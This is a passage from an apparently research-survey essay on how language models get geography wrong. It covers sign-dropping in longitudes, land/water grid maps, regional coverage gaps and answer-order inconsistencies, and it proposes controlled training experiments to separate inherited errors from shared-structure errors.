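Some language models seem to place Brest, at the western tip of Brittany, in Champagne, on the far side of Paris, because they leave out the minus sign in its longitude. People who are vague about French geography may put Brest too close to Paris, but they don't put it east of the city. No known habit of human spatial memory would produce the models' mistake, so it is a good example of a learning artifact.

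### A lost minus sign

Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, asked 29 open models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France. The best, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, was off by 87 kilometres on average. To show the errors, they redrew the outline of France by connecting the positions a model gave for towns near the border. An earlier Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced a much more distorted outline, and the worst distortions came from trouble with negative numbers.

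The Greenwich meridian, where longitude is zero, passes through western France. In decimal notation, places west of it have negative longitudes, so Brest is at −4.49. A model writes this number one token at a time. The division varies between models, but a typical one is a minus sign, a 4, a point, another 4 and a 9. Ordinary training gives all these tokens the same weight, although they matter very differently. A wrong last digit moves Brest by 7 kilometres at most, while a missing minus sign moves it to the other side of the meridian:

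distance moved ≈ 2 × longitude × 111.2 km × cos(latitude)

A degree of longitude is 111.2 kilometres long at the equator, and the cosine of the latitude accounts for its shortening towards the poles. For Brest, at 48.39 degrees north, this gives 2 × 4.49 × 111.2 × 0.664, or about 663 kilometres.

| City | True longitude | Without the minus sign | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caen | −0.37 | 0.37 | 54 km |
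| Rennes | −1.68 | 1.68 | 249 km |
| Brest | −4.49 | 4.49 | 663 km |

Decoupes and Guille found that the farther west a town really is, the farther east several Mistral and Llama models placed it. Brittany appeared as a mirror image, with the towns nearest its tip shifted the most.

Scoring errors may account for part of the folded map. A program extracted the coordinates from each answer and converted them to decimals, and the researchers mention that unusual characters in the smaller models' answers sometimes made it cut off everything after the whole degrees. They print an answer from the 7-billion-parameter model that correctly puts La Rochelle at 1° 20′ W. If the program sometimes missed the "W" in such answers, it would have created some of the folding itself. The researchers attribute the folding to the models, but their code is public, so someone could check.

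Masis and O'Connor also found flipped signs when they asked models for the rectangle of latitudes and longitudes that encloses a described place (*Coordinates from Context*). In 100 random answers from each model, they found 15 flipped signs for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, 3 for one with 72 billion, 2 for a Llama model with 70 billion and none for one with 405 billion. When the prompt included the coordinates of other places in the description, the smallest model's count fell to 1.

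Masis and O'Connor suspect that models drop the minus sign from western longitudes because texts use two notations. Some writers give Houston's longitude as "95.37° W" and others as "−95.37", so the same digits often appear without a minus sign. If a model copies the digits from the first notation but leaves out the "W", the coordinates put Houston in Tibet. The error would then come from the text, but it wouldn't be inherited, because both notations are correct.

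Other slips with numbers can move places even farther. Truong and colleagues tested 14 models on GPS coordinates. In one example, GPT-4.1 converted a position in Somalia to degrees, minutes and seconds and got every digit right, but it swapped the letters N and E, which moved the position to southern France, about 6,000 kilometres away. For a town in Kenya, it dropped one digit from a grid reference in metres, which put the town in Antarctica. Most of its 121 conversion errors were scoring artifacts, such as writing 30.43 where the answer key had 30.4.

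People also leave out minus signs when they type coordinates into a spreadsheet, but this doesn't change where they think Brest is. The same may be true of a model, which could write the wrong longitude for Brest and still answer correctly that Brest is west of Rennes.

### Maps of land and water

An informal experiment went in the other direction, from coordinates to geography. The experimenter laid a grid over the world, usually with a point every two degrees, and asked a wide range of models about each point separately. The model had to say only "Land" or "Water". The shade of the point on the resulting map showed

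probability of land = P("Land") ÷ (P("Land") + P("Water"))

where the P's are the probabilities that the model gave to the two words. For models that don't reveal these, the experimenter usually repeated the question a few times and took the proportion.

The maps from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models changed steadily with model size. The map from the smallest, with 500 million parameters, showed the whole world as land. At 1.5 billion, the map had a vague concentration of land in the northeast and little in the southwest. At 7 billion, it had separate smooth blobs for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania. Africa and South America became recognisable in the next size up, and edges were sharper in the models above that. The best maps, including those from GPT-4.1 and the largest Llama 3 model, had clear coastlines. Training also mattered, since a version of Qwen 2.5 adapted for programming did much worse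 than the ordinary one.

A model that had only memorised the coordinates of towns should produce spots of land around cities and guesswork in between. These models produced blobs instead, so they seem to have learned roughly which ranges of latitude and longitude contain land. Truong and colleagues found something similar when they shifted coordinates at random, typically by up to a kilometre. The models still named the right country about 80 percent of the time, whatever the size of the shift. This is a fairly easy test, though, since moving a point by a kilometre rarely takes it into another country.

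People who draw the world from memory also make the continents too smooth, so the blobs alone aren't clearly inhuman. One of the mid-sized Qwen maps had a stranger feature, a cross along the points where the latitude and longitude were the same number, as in 20° N, 20° E. No real geographic feature follows those lines. The repeated number in the question evidently affected the model's answers, which makes the cross one of the clearest learning artifacts in any of these tests.

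A model that produces a bad map of this kind may still know geography. Few people who can sketch South America could say whether 28° S, 54° W is on land. Similarly, GPT-4 has written code that draws recognisable outlines of some countries, which requires knowledge that questions about single points may not reveal.

The experimenter chose not to score the maps, so the comparisons were made by eye. It would be worth measuring whether the maps place South America too far west or Europe too far south, as they would if the models shared people's alignment bias. General difficulty with numbers gives no reason to expect those two shifts.

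### Austria's federal states

In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi and colleagues used a finer grid to reconstruct Austria's nine federal states. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the coordinates of 840 points spaced 10 kilometres apart, asked five times which state each point was in, and kept the most common answer. GPT-4o was right for 81 percent of the points and Gemini for 86 percent.

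The published scores allow a rough reconstruction of how large GPT-4o made some of the states.

| State | Points really in it | Points GPT-4o put in it | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrol | 125 | about 169 | 125 |
| Salzburg | 73 | about 66 | 34 |
| Burgenland | 37 | about 53 | 30 |
| Vorarlberg | 26 | 18 | 18 |

Tyrol was about a third too large, partly because it included land from Vorarlberg, whose only Austrian neighbor is Tyrol. GPT-4o's Salzburg was nearly the right size, but about half of it was in the wrong place. Gemini correctly identified 88 percent of the real Salzburg, so a model can learn where the state is.

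GPT-4o may simply have favoured "Tyrol" as an answer for the mountainous west, a bit like the models that answered "northwest" whenever they were unsure. It does not seem to have used the well-known coordinates of cities to assign each point to the nearest state capital. It got every point in Tyrol right, including Kitzbühel, which is closer to the city of Salzburg than to Innsbruck, the Tyrolean capital.

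The researchers also asked for the height of each point above sea level. On average, GPT-4o's answers were 114 metres too low and Gemini's were 44 metres too low. Writers give the heights of towns much more often than those of random mountainsides, and most Alpine towns are in valleys, so models may have learned the heights of the places people write about.

### Errors where little has been written

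Dropping the minus sign from a longitude in Brittany causes an error however much the model has read about the region. Other errors come from uneven coverage, because the training corpus contains much more text about some places than others. These errors resemble people's ignorance of distant places, but what people know depends partly on where they live. Someone in Nairobi probably knows Kenya better than Ohio, and the reverse is probably true of someone in Cleveland. A model's strong and weak areas depend on its corpus and stay the same whoever asks the question.

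Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, chose 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries and asked four small or older models to name the country each point was in. The table gives average scores out of 20 for two of the models.

| Continent | Llama 3.1, 8 billion: right country | Llama 3.1, 8 billion: right continent | Llama 3.3, 70 billion: right country |
|---|---|---|---|
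| Europe | 13.3 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| North America | 10.1 | 17.0 | 6.3 |
| South America | 9.4 | 18.5 | 6.1 |
| Asia | 7.9 | 15.5 | 2.6 |
| Africa | 3.3 | 15.7 | 1.5 |

When a point was in Africa, the smaller Llama usually identified the continent but rarely the country. The layout of the borders is unlikely to explain the gap between Africa and Europe. Africa has more countries, but most European countries are smaller and so harder to identify.

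The larger Llama did worse everywhere, and often just answered "China" or "Italy". How often it named a country correlated at 0.61 with the country's population and 0.54 with the size of its economy. Stillman and Kruspe had compressed this model to fit their hardware by storing its parameters less precisely, which may have contributed to its errors. People forget, but their memories are not compressed in this way. Decoupes and Guille found that stronger compression reliably made coordinates harder to read from a model's activations. With 4 bits per parameter, models of 70 and 72 billion parameters did no better than uncompressed ones of 7 or 14 billion.

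Newer models also do better on some regions than others. When Truong and colleagues gave models coordinates and asked for the city, the average score was 14.7 percent in North America and 11.0 in Western Europe, but 4.5 in Africa, 3.8 in East Asia and 2.6 in South Asia. Regional differences were much smaller when the models did calculations with coordinates, as one would expect if they lack knowledge of places rather than skill at arithmetic. The scores for Asian cities may be low partly because their romanised names have many possible spellings.

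In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), models had to fill in missing parts of recorded journeys. Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models did up to 50 percent worse in Africa than in North America. GPT-4.1 was unusually good in South Asia, where most of its successes were hiking trails in Bhutan. Hikers write a lot about Bhutan's trails, so coverage could explain this exception too, though the researchers suggest only that it may be a quirk of the model. The models also did badly in Oceania, which is harder to explain, since English-speaking Australians and New Zealanders presumably write about their roads as much as anyone.

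Other evidence also fits poorly with a simple division between the West and the rest. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists drawn from Wikipedia, found the lowest scores for Africa and Asia across all model families, but models scored as well on South America as on North America and Europe. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which combined questions about time and place, a 70-billion-parameter Llama did best on African countries and significantly worse on North America, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Most African countries have one time zone and don't change their clocks, so the questions about them may have been easier.

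Coverage doesn't seem to explain mistakes about direction, either. When Truong and colleagues asked for the direction between two named cities, the models averaged 48 percent in North America, 56 percent in Africa and 60 percent in Eastern Europe. These scores deserve little weight because some of the answers in the key are doubtful, but they give no sign that models are better at directions in the places that appear most in their training text. More text about Toronto may well include more sentences that associate it with the north.

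The amount of text about a place also affects whether a model assumes a question refers to it. GPT-4.1 had to pick the outlier from a list of places that included Rye. It assumed this was the town in East Sussex, England, and chose a town in Russia. The answer key was based on Rye in Victoria, Australia. Someone from Brighton would have made the same assumption as the model, while someone from Melbourne might have thought of the Australian town first. The mistake is partly due to the question, which didn't specify which Rye was intended.

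*Location Not Found* (2026) measured this kind of default in 32 models, using questions, in several languages, whose answers depend on an unnamed country. American answers made up 26 percent of the reference data but 50 percent of the models' answers. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. People also tend to assume that a question is about their own country, but most of these models default to America even when the question is in another language.

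The language of the question can also affect how accurately coordinates can be read from a model's activations. Decoupes and Guille usually recovered French locations most accurately when they asked for the coordinates in French, although one of the Llama models was an exception.

### Asking the same question backwards

A model with little information about two places should still be consistent about which is farther south. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to compare two things and then swapping them. One question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered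 no in 126 of 200 attempts, with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

To rule out that explanation, the study added another 2,650 pairs of locations. When a question was about latitude, the two places had almost the same longitude, and vice versa. The models reasoned step by step and answered both versions of each question ten times. A pair counted as inconsistent if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that type of question.

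| Model | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.06% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.02% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

The bias seems to depend more on the type of question, such as whether one American city is south of another, than on the particular places. Arcuschin and colleagues partly predicted it from a Llama model's activations before the model began to reason. They haven't established the cause, and they caution that changing the wording might instead change which facts a model recalls.

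This differs from the lopsided distances that students reported on the Arizona State campus. Their answers depended on which place was the landmark, whereas here the answer depends on a preference for "yes" or "no". People have such preferences too, but they aren't part of a mental map. The study couldn't have found the human kind of asymmetry, because it excluded well-known places and counted only inconsistencies that followed the yes/no preference. A proper comparison would involve asking a model for the distance from an obscure building to a famous one, and then for the reverse in a separate conversation. Nobody seems to have done this on any scale.

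Models are much worse at reversing a whole route. In *TurnBack*, their reversed directions led back to the start in only 4.0 to 11.9 percent of cases, even for routes under a kilometre long with three to five turns. The same model often gave a different route when asked again. Without human scores for comparison, it is hard to say how bad this is, although most people can retrace a short everyday walk.

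An irrelevant word can change a model's answer about direction. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* describes a small model that, after training, got all but 5 of 5,760 direction questions right. In all five, someone was unicycling south-east along the south-west side of a road, and the model put the road to the north-west instead of the north-east. The researchers call this proof that small models match familiar sentences instead of mapping space. Five versions of one sentence can't support so general a claim, but a person who understood the scene would give the same answer however the traveller was moving.

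Some mistakes caused by a change of setting look more human. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) found that models in a conversation often judged directions from the name of an area or street and ignored the coordinates they were given. One small Qwen model concluded that neither of two places in Cambridge was south of the other because both were in the east of town. People also judge places by the area that contains them, as they do with Reno and San Diego, but they at least use a fact about the relevant axis. The model used an east-west fact to answer a north-south question.

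### Telling the causes apart

Suppose that a model puts Brest 260 kilometres too far east. It might have confused Brest with Rennes, shifted it towards the average location for France or made a random mistake, but we can't tell which from this error alone. The causes are easier to tell apart with several towns. The last column below assumes that the model moves every town halfway towards an invented French average longitude of 2.5 degrees east.

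| City | True longitude | Lost minus sign | Pulled towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brest | −4.49 | 4.49 | −1.0 |
| Rennes | −1.68 | 1.68 | 0.4 |
| Caen | −0.37 | 0.37 | 1.1 |

Both errors move all three cities east, but a lost minus sign reverses their order, while a pull towards the regional average keeps it. An average error in kilometres does not show which kind of error occurred, but a graph of predicted against true longitude can. Lost signs would put the western towns on a line with a slope of −1, a regional pull would give a slope between 0 and 1, and pure noise would scatter the points around the correct line. If the model substitutes famous towns for obscure ones, the points should bunch at a few longitudes.

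Broad labels for mistakes can also hide their causes. *DATUM* (2026) cites a division of geographic errors into ignorance, vagueness and inconsistent reasoning, but inconsistency could come from a dropped minus sign, a preference for "no" or an unfamiliar word. A question printed in the same paper shows why the answer key needs checking first. It asks for the direction from Copenhagen's central station to the Little Mermaid statue and offers only north, south, east and west. From the coordinates given, the statue is about 44 degrees east of north, so "north" is barely a better answer than "east".

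A pattern of answers would also help explain a mistake about Toronto and Portland. Asking both "Is Toronto north of Portland?" and "Is Portland north of Toronto?" would reveal a bias towards "yes" or "no". If a model put Toronto farther north both times, and made the same mistake about other pairs whose countries suggest the wrong order, the most likely explanation would be that it groups places by country. But researchers couldn't tell an inherited error from a shared-structure one without knowing exactly what the training text said.

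## What kind of map does a model learn when researchers control the text?

Researchers can know exactly what a model's training text contains if they write it themselves. Several groups have done this, using invented places or real ones under code names so that the models could not have learned popular beliefs about them. None was looking for human distortions, but their results show what map a model can learn when every statement in the text is true, and therefore which errors can arise without human mistakes.

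### An invented map in exact distances

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, scattered 1,024 places at random over a square map 100 kilometres wide. They further trained a small, 500-million-parameter Qwen model on sentences giving the exact distance and compass bearing from one place to another, then tested it on pairs that had never appeared together. Whenever they held out A to B, they also held out B to A, so the model couldn't just reverse a training sentence.

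| Share of pairs in training | Average error in distance | Average error in bearing | Average error of coordinate probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11% | 0.79% | 1.2 km |
| 60% | 0.85% | 3.67% | 1.3 km |
| 40% | 2.63% | 5.36% | 2.1 km |

With the most training data, the model's error on a distance of 50 kilometres would typically be about 55 metres. It did almost as well on 1,000 real places in Shanghai with their names disguised.

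The paper's title is a little misleading, because the descriptions weren't local. Xia and colleagues drew the training pairs at random from the whole map, so many pairs joined places that were far apart. One exact distance and bearing from a known place is enough to locate another, but in the 80 percent condition each place appeared with about 800 others. Hardly any real text gives this much information about where places are.

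Still, the result shows that learning geography from sentences does not have to distort it. The map had no countries or states, so it could not have produced hierarchical bias. The text would need regions, mistakes or some other feature it lacked to produce that error.

### What the probes could and couldn't read

The probe in the table is a small neural network that predicts a place's coordinates from the activations for its name. A linear probe also worked but was less precise, with an average error of 5 kilometres and an R² of 0.97 for one coordinate and 0.99 for the other.

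The two kinds of probe differed much more when Xia and colleagues gave them the activations for two places and had them predict the distance between the places. The nonlinear probe had an R² of 1.00, while the linear one managed only 0.20. This looks like a serious flaw in the model's map, but it follows from the formula for distance:

distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Moving the first place east brings it closer to places east of it and takes it farther from places west of it, so over many pairs no single weight on x₁ helps. Even with the true coordinates of both places, a linear probe would have an R² of about zero on a map like this one. The low score is therefore not evidence about whether the map is accurate.

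Xia and colleagues also trained a second version of the model only on questions and answers, adjusting it only according to how well it predicted the answers. Its errors on unseen pairs fell to 0.003 percent for distance and 0.025 percent for bearing. Surprisingly, its map was much poorer than the first version's, at least where the researchers applied the probe. The nonlinear probe missed the true locations by 23 kilometres on average, compared with 39 for a model that had learned nothing about the places.

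Xia and colleagues think this happened because the training did not reward the model for predicting the place names. The model may compute the locations only when it reaches the end of the question, or in an earlier layer than the one they probed, so a poor probe result for Toronto would not show that a model will answer badly about Toronto.

### Detours are not mistakes in the text

In a second stage, Xia and colleagues trained the model on directions for the fastest routes between places on a grid of roads with different speeds. For pairs of places whose route it had never seen, the model gave exactly the right route 84 percent of the time. The researchers then changed one step in routes the model had got right and let it continue from there.

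| Change to one step | Next road was a valid choice | Average distance from destination at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Different road | 12% | 27 km |
| Different distance | 59% | 20 km |
| Opposite direction | 44% | 56 km |

Xia and colleagues made these changes during the test, in the route that the model was writing. All the routes in the training text were correct, so the changes are not comparable to human mistakes in a corpus. The experiment tests whether the model can recover from a detour, and does not show whether it would inherit errors from its training text.

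Recovery was better at junctions where many of the training routes turned, so the model seems to have known the busy parts of the network best. Researchers had seen something similar with real streets. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), models trained on Manhattan taxi rides planned routes well but handled detours badly, and the street map implied by their answers looked little like Manhattan. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) objects that a map reconstructed from answers can't show whether the model has an incoherent internal map or loses its place on a good one. The same doubt applies to the invented roads. Researchers could settle it by using a probe to read the model's position just after a detour.

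### How often the text mentions two places together

Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, used much cruder text to find out why older methods could recover maps from newspapers. They invented three maps of 20 cities, with the cities scattered at random, gathered in clusters or arranged in a circle. For every pair, they wrote a statement such as "A is north of B" or "A is near to B". Each corpus contained 10,000 statements. In half of the corpora, every pair appeared equally often, and in the other half nearby pairs appeared more often. (The formula they print would favour distant pairs, but the results fit their description, so it is probably a slip.)

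They then rebuilt the maps with four word-statistics methods and with a fifth method that stores every statement separately. The table shows how well the results for the random map matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Near/far, all pairs equally often | Near/far, nearby pairs more often | Compass, all pairs equally often | Compass, nearby pairs more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
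| Latent semantic analysis | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| CBOW | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| GloVe | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Positive PMI | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Stored statements | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The four older methods needed nearby cities to occur together more often than distant ones. Avery and colleagues describe this as a need for direct co-occurrence, but they varied how often cities occurred together, and every pair did so even in the evenly sampled corpora.

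When nearby pairs were more common, the content of the statements hardly mattered. On all three maps, GloVe and positive PMI got the same scores, to two decimal places, from compass directions as from "near" and "far". Positive PMI relates two names only by how often they occur together, so replacing "Reno is west of San Diego" with the false "Reno is east of San Diego" wouldn't change its map. Such a method can't inherit a false statement about direction, but it will place Houston too close to Dallas if writers often mention the two together. Border bias could arise this way, as a shared-structure error.

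The fifth method compares two cities through their relations to a third. If A and B are both far from C, the method treats this as evidence that A and B are close together. Because it uses the content of the statements, it recovered the maps whether or not nearby pairs were more common. It could, in principle, learn from a false statement.

Modern language models seem closer to the fifth method in this respect. Xia's training pairs were evenly sampled, the condition in which the older methods mostly failed, but the Qwen model still learned an excellent map. The comparison is imperfect because its text gave exact distances instead of "near" and "far". *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports another difference from simple association. Models that had memorised only the direct links between points in a network arranged the points according to the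 layout of the whole network.

Even simple word statistics may depend less on direct co-occurrence in ordinary writing than in Avery's corpora, which contained only city names and a few relation words. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the months still formed a circle in the embeddings. Other words, perhaps those for weather and holidays, must have provided the information about their order. The vocabulary that places in a region share could do the same for cities.

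### Real cities under code names

A model trained only on true statements can still learn a map whose parts are badly joined. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small models from scratch on statements about 5,075 real cities. The statements identified each city only by a code and never gave its coordinates. The seven kinds of statement included distances, angles and compass directions.

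The kind of statement affected the shape of the map. A model trained only on angles arranged the cities on a fairly smooth surface, while one trained only on compass directions put them in fragmented clusters, perhaps because one compass word covers many positions. Training on two or more kinds of statement made the maps more regular and more alike. Most writers say "north of" far more often than they give a bearing in degrees, so ordinary prose alone may produce a more clustered map than Xia's sentences did.

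Park also followed the angle model during training. The model first grouped nearby cities and only later arranged them into a world map. If large language models learn in the same order, places that rarely appear in their training text may be grouped but never arranged into a map. This would fit the probing results, which show much more about countries than about positions within them, but nobody has traced the process in a large model.

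Park then took a model that had already learned all seven kinds of statement and trained it on statements about Atlantis, a group of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. A probe fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when the new statements included distances as when they did not. When Atlantis was in the text from the start, the model placed its cities as accurately as the others. The new statements were all true, so the error is a learning artifact that depends on the order of training.

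Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, came closer to testing regional grouping. They divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world. In one version of the text, no statement linked a city in one group with a city in the other, and the models learned two separate maps. To test how well the maps fitted together, Yang and Park taught the models to answer a new kind of question, about the angle between two lines joining cities, using only lines within one group. Then they asked about lines that involved both groups.

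None of 30 attempts with these models scored above 0.205, the threshold that Yang and Park set for real success. Adding statements after the initial training to link the groups didn't help, and none of another 25 attempts passed the threshold. The late statements blurred the two maps together without joining them properly.

This is the best evidence so far that true statements grouped by region can damage a model's geography, but it doesn't yet show a human bias. Tversky's students consistently placed Europe too far south relative to the United States. Yang and Park measured how often the models were right, but not the direction of their errors. If each model puts the Americas somewhere different, the models have just failed to learn where the continents lie relative to each other. But if they usually put the Americas level with Europe, then models that have never seen a picture would share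 people's alignment bias.

Models often connected the two groups poorly in their maps even when the training text mixed them. Yang and Park trained 278 models on statements that linked the two groups freely, varying only the random starting numbers and the order of the text. After learning the new question, 216 of them stayed at or below the threshold and the best scored 0.50, though all had learned the original statements about equally well. In a separate set of models, supplying the true coordinates internally raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.90, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17, so the models' own maps were limiting their scores. Comparing two training texts therefore requires many models for each, because a single model's map could be good or bad by chance.

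Researchers can also hide a city's name from a model that already knows geography. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), they trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places called only "City" and a number. When asked which city a number stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. To test the Toronto error the same way, researchers could train a model on the true distances and directions between an unnamed Toronto and other cities, then ask whether the unnamed city is north of Portland. If the model answered correctly until it worked out that the city was in Canada, knowing the country would be the likely source of the error.

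### Descriptions written by people

The studies described so far used text that no one would write, but Chu and colleagues trained their models on Airbnb descriptions written by hosts, over 220,000 for Los Angeles and a similar number for London. They divided each city into squares, about half a kilometre wide in Los Angeles and a little over a kilometre in London, and left a fifth of the squares out of training. Many of the unseen locations were therefore only a short walk from ones that the models had trained on.

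Written coordinates worked better for recall and the smooth numerical code worked better in unseen districts, but the differences were small, as the scores for gpt-oss-20b in Los Angeles show. These scores measure how similar in meaning the model's descriptions were to the hosts', where 1 is a perfect match.

| Form of the location | Locations in training | Squares left out |
|---|---|---|
| Written coordinates | 0.558 | 0.533 |
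| Smooth code | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Arbitrary label for the square | 0.513 | 0.492 |

Written coordinates did not give better recall with every model and city. Copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.521 in the unseen squares, higher than the arbitrary labels scored. Those labels identify a square without showing which squares are next to it.

These descriptions also contain the hosts' exaggerations. The researchers had a language model extract phrases such as "five-minute walk from the beach" and told it to keep to what the host had written. In an appendix, Chu and colleagues suggest that their models may inherit a systematic bias in travel distances from this text. They give examples but no measurement, so this is only a hint of inherited error, though the most direct one in any of these training studies. Because every listing has coordinates, they could compare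 the hosts' walking times with realistic ones, then check whether the models shorten walks in the unseen squares by a similar amount.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

On balance, the training studies favour shared structure over inheritance, mostly because they examined little else. Avery's corpora show that the pattern of mentions can shape a map even when every statement is true, and Yang and Park's show that separating regions can make a map worse. Apart from the Airbnb listings, none of the texts contained human mistakes for a model to inherit. Xia's model learned the content of its sentences very precisely, which suggests that it would learn false sentences too, but nobody knows whether a few false sentences would shift a place whose position had been fixed by hundreds of true ones.

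Nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical models on true and distorted versions of the same geography and compared their errors. The experiment would need three texts about the same American cities, with the same number of statements about each city and the same facts about which state it is in. The first would contain true statements about pairs of cities chosen evenly across the country. The second would describe the same pairs with human-style distortions. The third would also be true, but most of its statements would compare cities within a state or describe whole states, such as "Nevada is east of California". None of the texts would compare San Diego with Reno, and researchers would then test each model on which of the two is farther west.

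| Training text | If only false statements cause the error | If only regional grouping causes it |
|---|---|---|
| True, pairs chosen evenly | Reno (correct) | Reno (correct) |
| Distorted, same pairs | San Diego | Reno (correct) |
| True, grouped by state | Reno (correct) | San Diego |

If models made the mistake whichever of the three texts they were trained on, the cause would more likely be the training method or the question. If they made it after training on either the distorted or the grouped text, but not the third, distortion and grouping would each be enough to cause it.

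Researchers could use the category-adjustment formula to generate the distortions. Suppose the average longitude of cities is 119.5 degrees west in California and 116.8 in Nevada, and writers put a weight of 0.36 on their memory of the city itself. San Diego is actually at 117.2 degrees west and Reno at 119.8.

San Diego: 0.36 × 117.2 + 0.64 × 119.5 = 118.7

Reno: 0.36 × 119.8 + 0.64 × 116.8 = 117.9

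The writers would then describe both cities as if San Diego were about 0.8 degrees west of Reno. A model could learn this error from their statements relating each city to others, such as Los Angeles or Las Vegas. Real writing mixes accurate and distorted statements, so it would be worth varying the share of distorted ones to find out what share is enough for a model to learn the error.

The grouped text would have to include enough statements linking cities in California with cities in Nevada to determine the right answer, so that a wrong answer would show the model had failed to use them. Without any such statements, San Diego would be a reasonable guess and not much of a distortion.

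A version with the distortions reversed would be a useful check. If the text shifted cities away from the middle of their states and a model did the same, regional grouping could not explain the model's shift. Researchers should also ask about many pairs besides San Diego and Reno, in both orders, and train dozens of models on each text from different random starts, given how much Yang and Park's models varied.

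None of this would be very expensive by the field's standards. Xia and colleagues trained their main model on four graphics processors, and Yang and Park trained hundreds of smaller models. People could also learn from shortened versions of the same texts, with invented names so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. If people and models made errors on the same pairs after learning from the true statements grouped by state, that would be a clear case of shared-structure error.

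## What do these errors show about world models learned from text?

When a model puts Reno east of San Diego, the mistake alone doesn't show that the model has no real picture of the world, or that it pictures the world as people do. Both conclusions depend on what counts as a world model, and people would still disagree about them even if a controlled experiment showed exactly why the model made the mistake.

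### Reading, use and coherence

There are at least three standards for a world model: researchers can read a property such as latitude from the model's activations, the model uses that property when it answers, and what it has learned is coherent enough for it to answer new kinds of question. A model can meet one standard and fail the others.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that covers reading and use. The world produces data, such as text, and a network turns the data first into activations and then into an answer. The activations contain a world model if a simple function of them, such as a linear probe, gives the same result as an easily described function of the world itself:

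probe(activations for "Toronto") ≈ latitude(Toronto)

To count as learned, the world model must also be impossible to extract from the input data with an equally simple function. It counts as causal only if it affects the output in a predictable way.

Li and colleagues say more work is needed before anyone can call Gurnee and Tegmark's map learned, since word counts already contain a rough linear model of geography. Barenholtz has since done some of that work. A probe on Llama-2 has an R² of about 0.5 before the first layer and 0.88 in a later layer, so the network adds a good deal, even if most of what it adds is knowledge of which country a place is in.

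The definition is deliberately weak. If someone replaced "latitude" in the formula with "average latitude of the country", a language model that represented only countries would satisfy it. That model would have a world model of countries, but not of positions within them. Asking whether a language model has a world model is therefore not very useful without specifying what the world model is of. Li and colleagues also suspect that general-purpose systems have at most local world models, which work only for some inputs, and they allow for networks that mix a world model with rules of thumb.

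A model's use of its spatial representations can be just as uneven. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, the model's answers followed edits to its representation of an object's position in all 100 attempts for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5 of 100 for "behind".

Coherence needs a separate test, because a network could meet the definition and still give inconsistent answers. Li and colleagues don't think good answers are enough to show a world model. A program could predict every game of tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and they see little point in calling that a model of the game.

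### Real places or the company that words keep

Gurnee and Tegmark hold that models trained on text build a real representation of space, not just a large collection of superficial statistics. They argue this partly because different kinds of place seem to share one scale. When they left out a whole type of place while fitting the probe, the largest model's average proximity error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, where guessing gives 0.5. They also set a single neuron that tracks dates to various values, which changed the decade that Llama-2 predicted for a famous song, book and film. This is good evidence that the model uses its representation of dates, but it doesn't show the same for places. They describe a fuller causal world model as a conjecture.

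Barenholtz suggests that the same structure could reflect how words relate to one another instead of what they refer to. He uses static embeddings as a baseline because whatever they achieve requires no processing of a name in context. He does not claim that language models lack world models. The models' advantage over the baseline could come from better word associations or from something different in kind, and his comparisons can't fully separate the two.

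He suggests testing items whose location differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. Toronto, for example, has mostly Canadian associations but lies south of Portland. The questions psychologists wrote to trick people are therefore useful in this debate too. If a model got hundreds of pairs like this right without reciting coordinates, regional vocabulary alone would be a poor explanation.

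Louwerse's position weakens the contrast between word associations and real spatial knowledge. As Recchia and Louwerse describe it, his symbol interdependency hypothesis holds that people rely heavily on language statistics and use perceptual knowledge, such as a mental picture of a map, only when the task prompts them to. Barsalou and his colleagues accept many of the same findings but argue that only perceptual simulation carries meaning, while word statistics are a shortcut good enough for some laboratory tasks. Recchia and Louwerse say their own results show only that people could combine the two sources, not that they do. Rinaldi and Marelli, who worked on the studies of Italian cities, also treat language as a source of spatial knowledge alongside perception.

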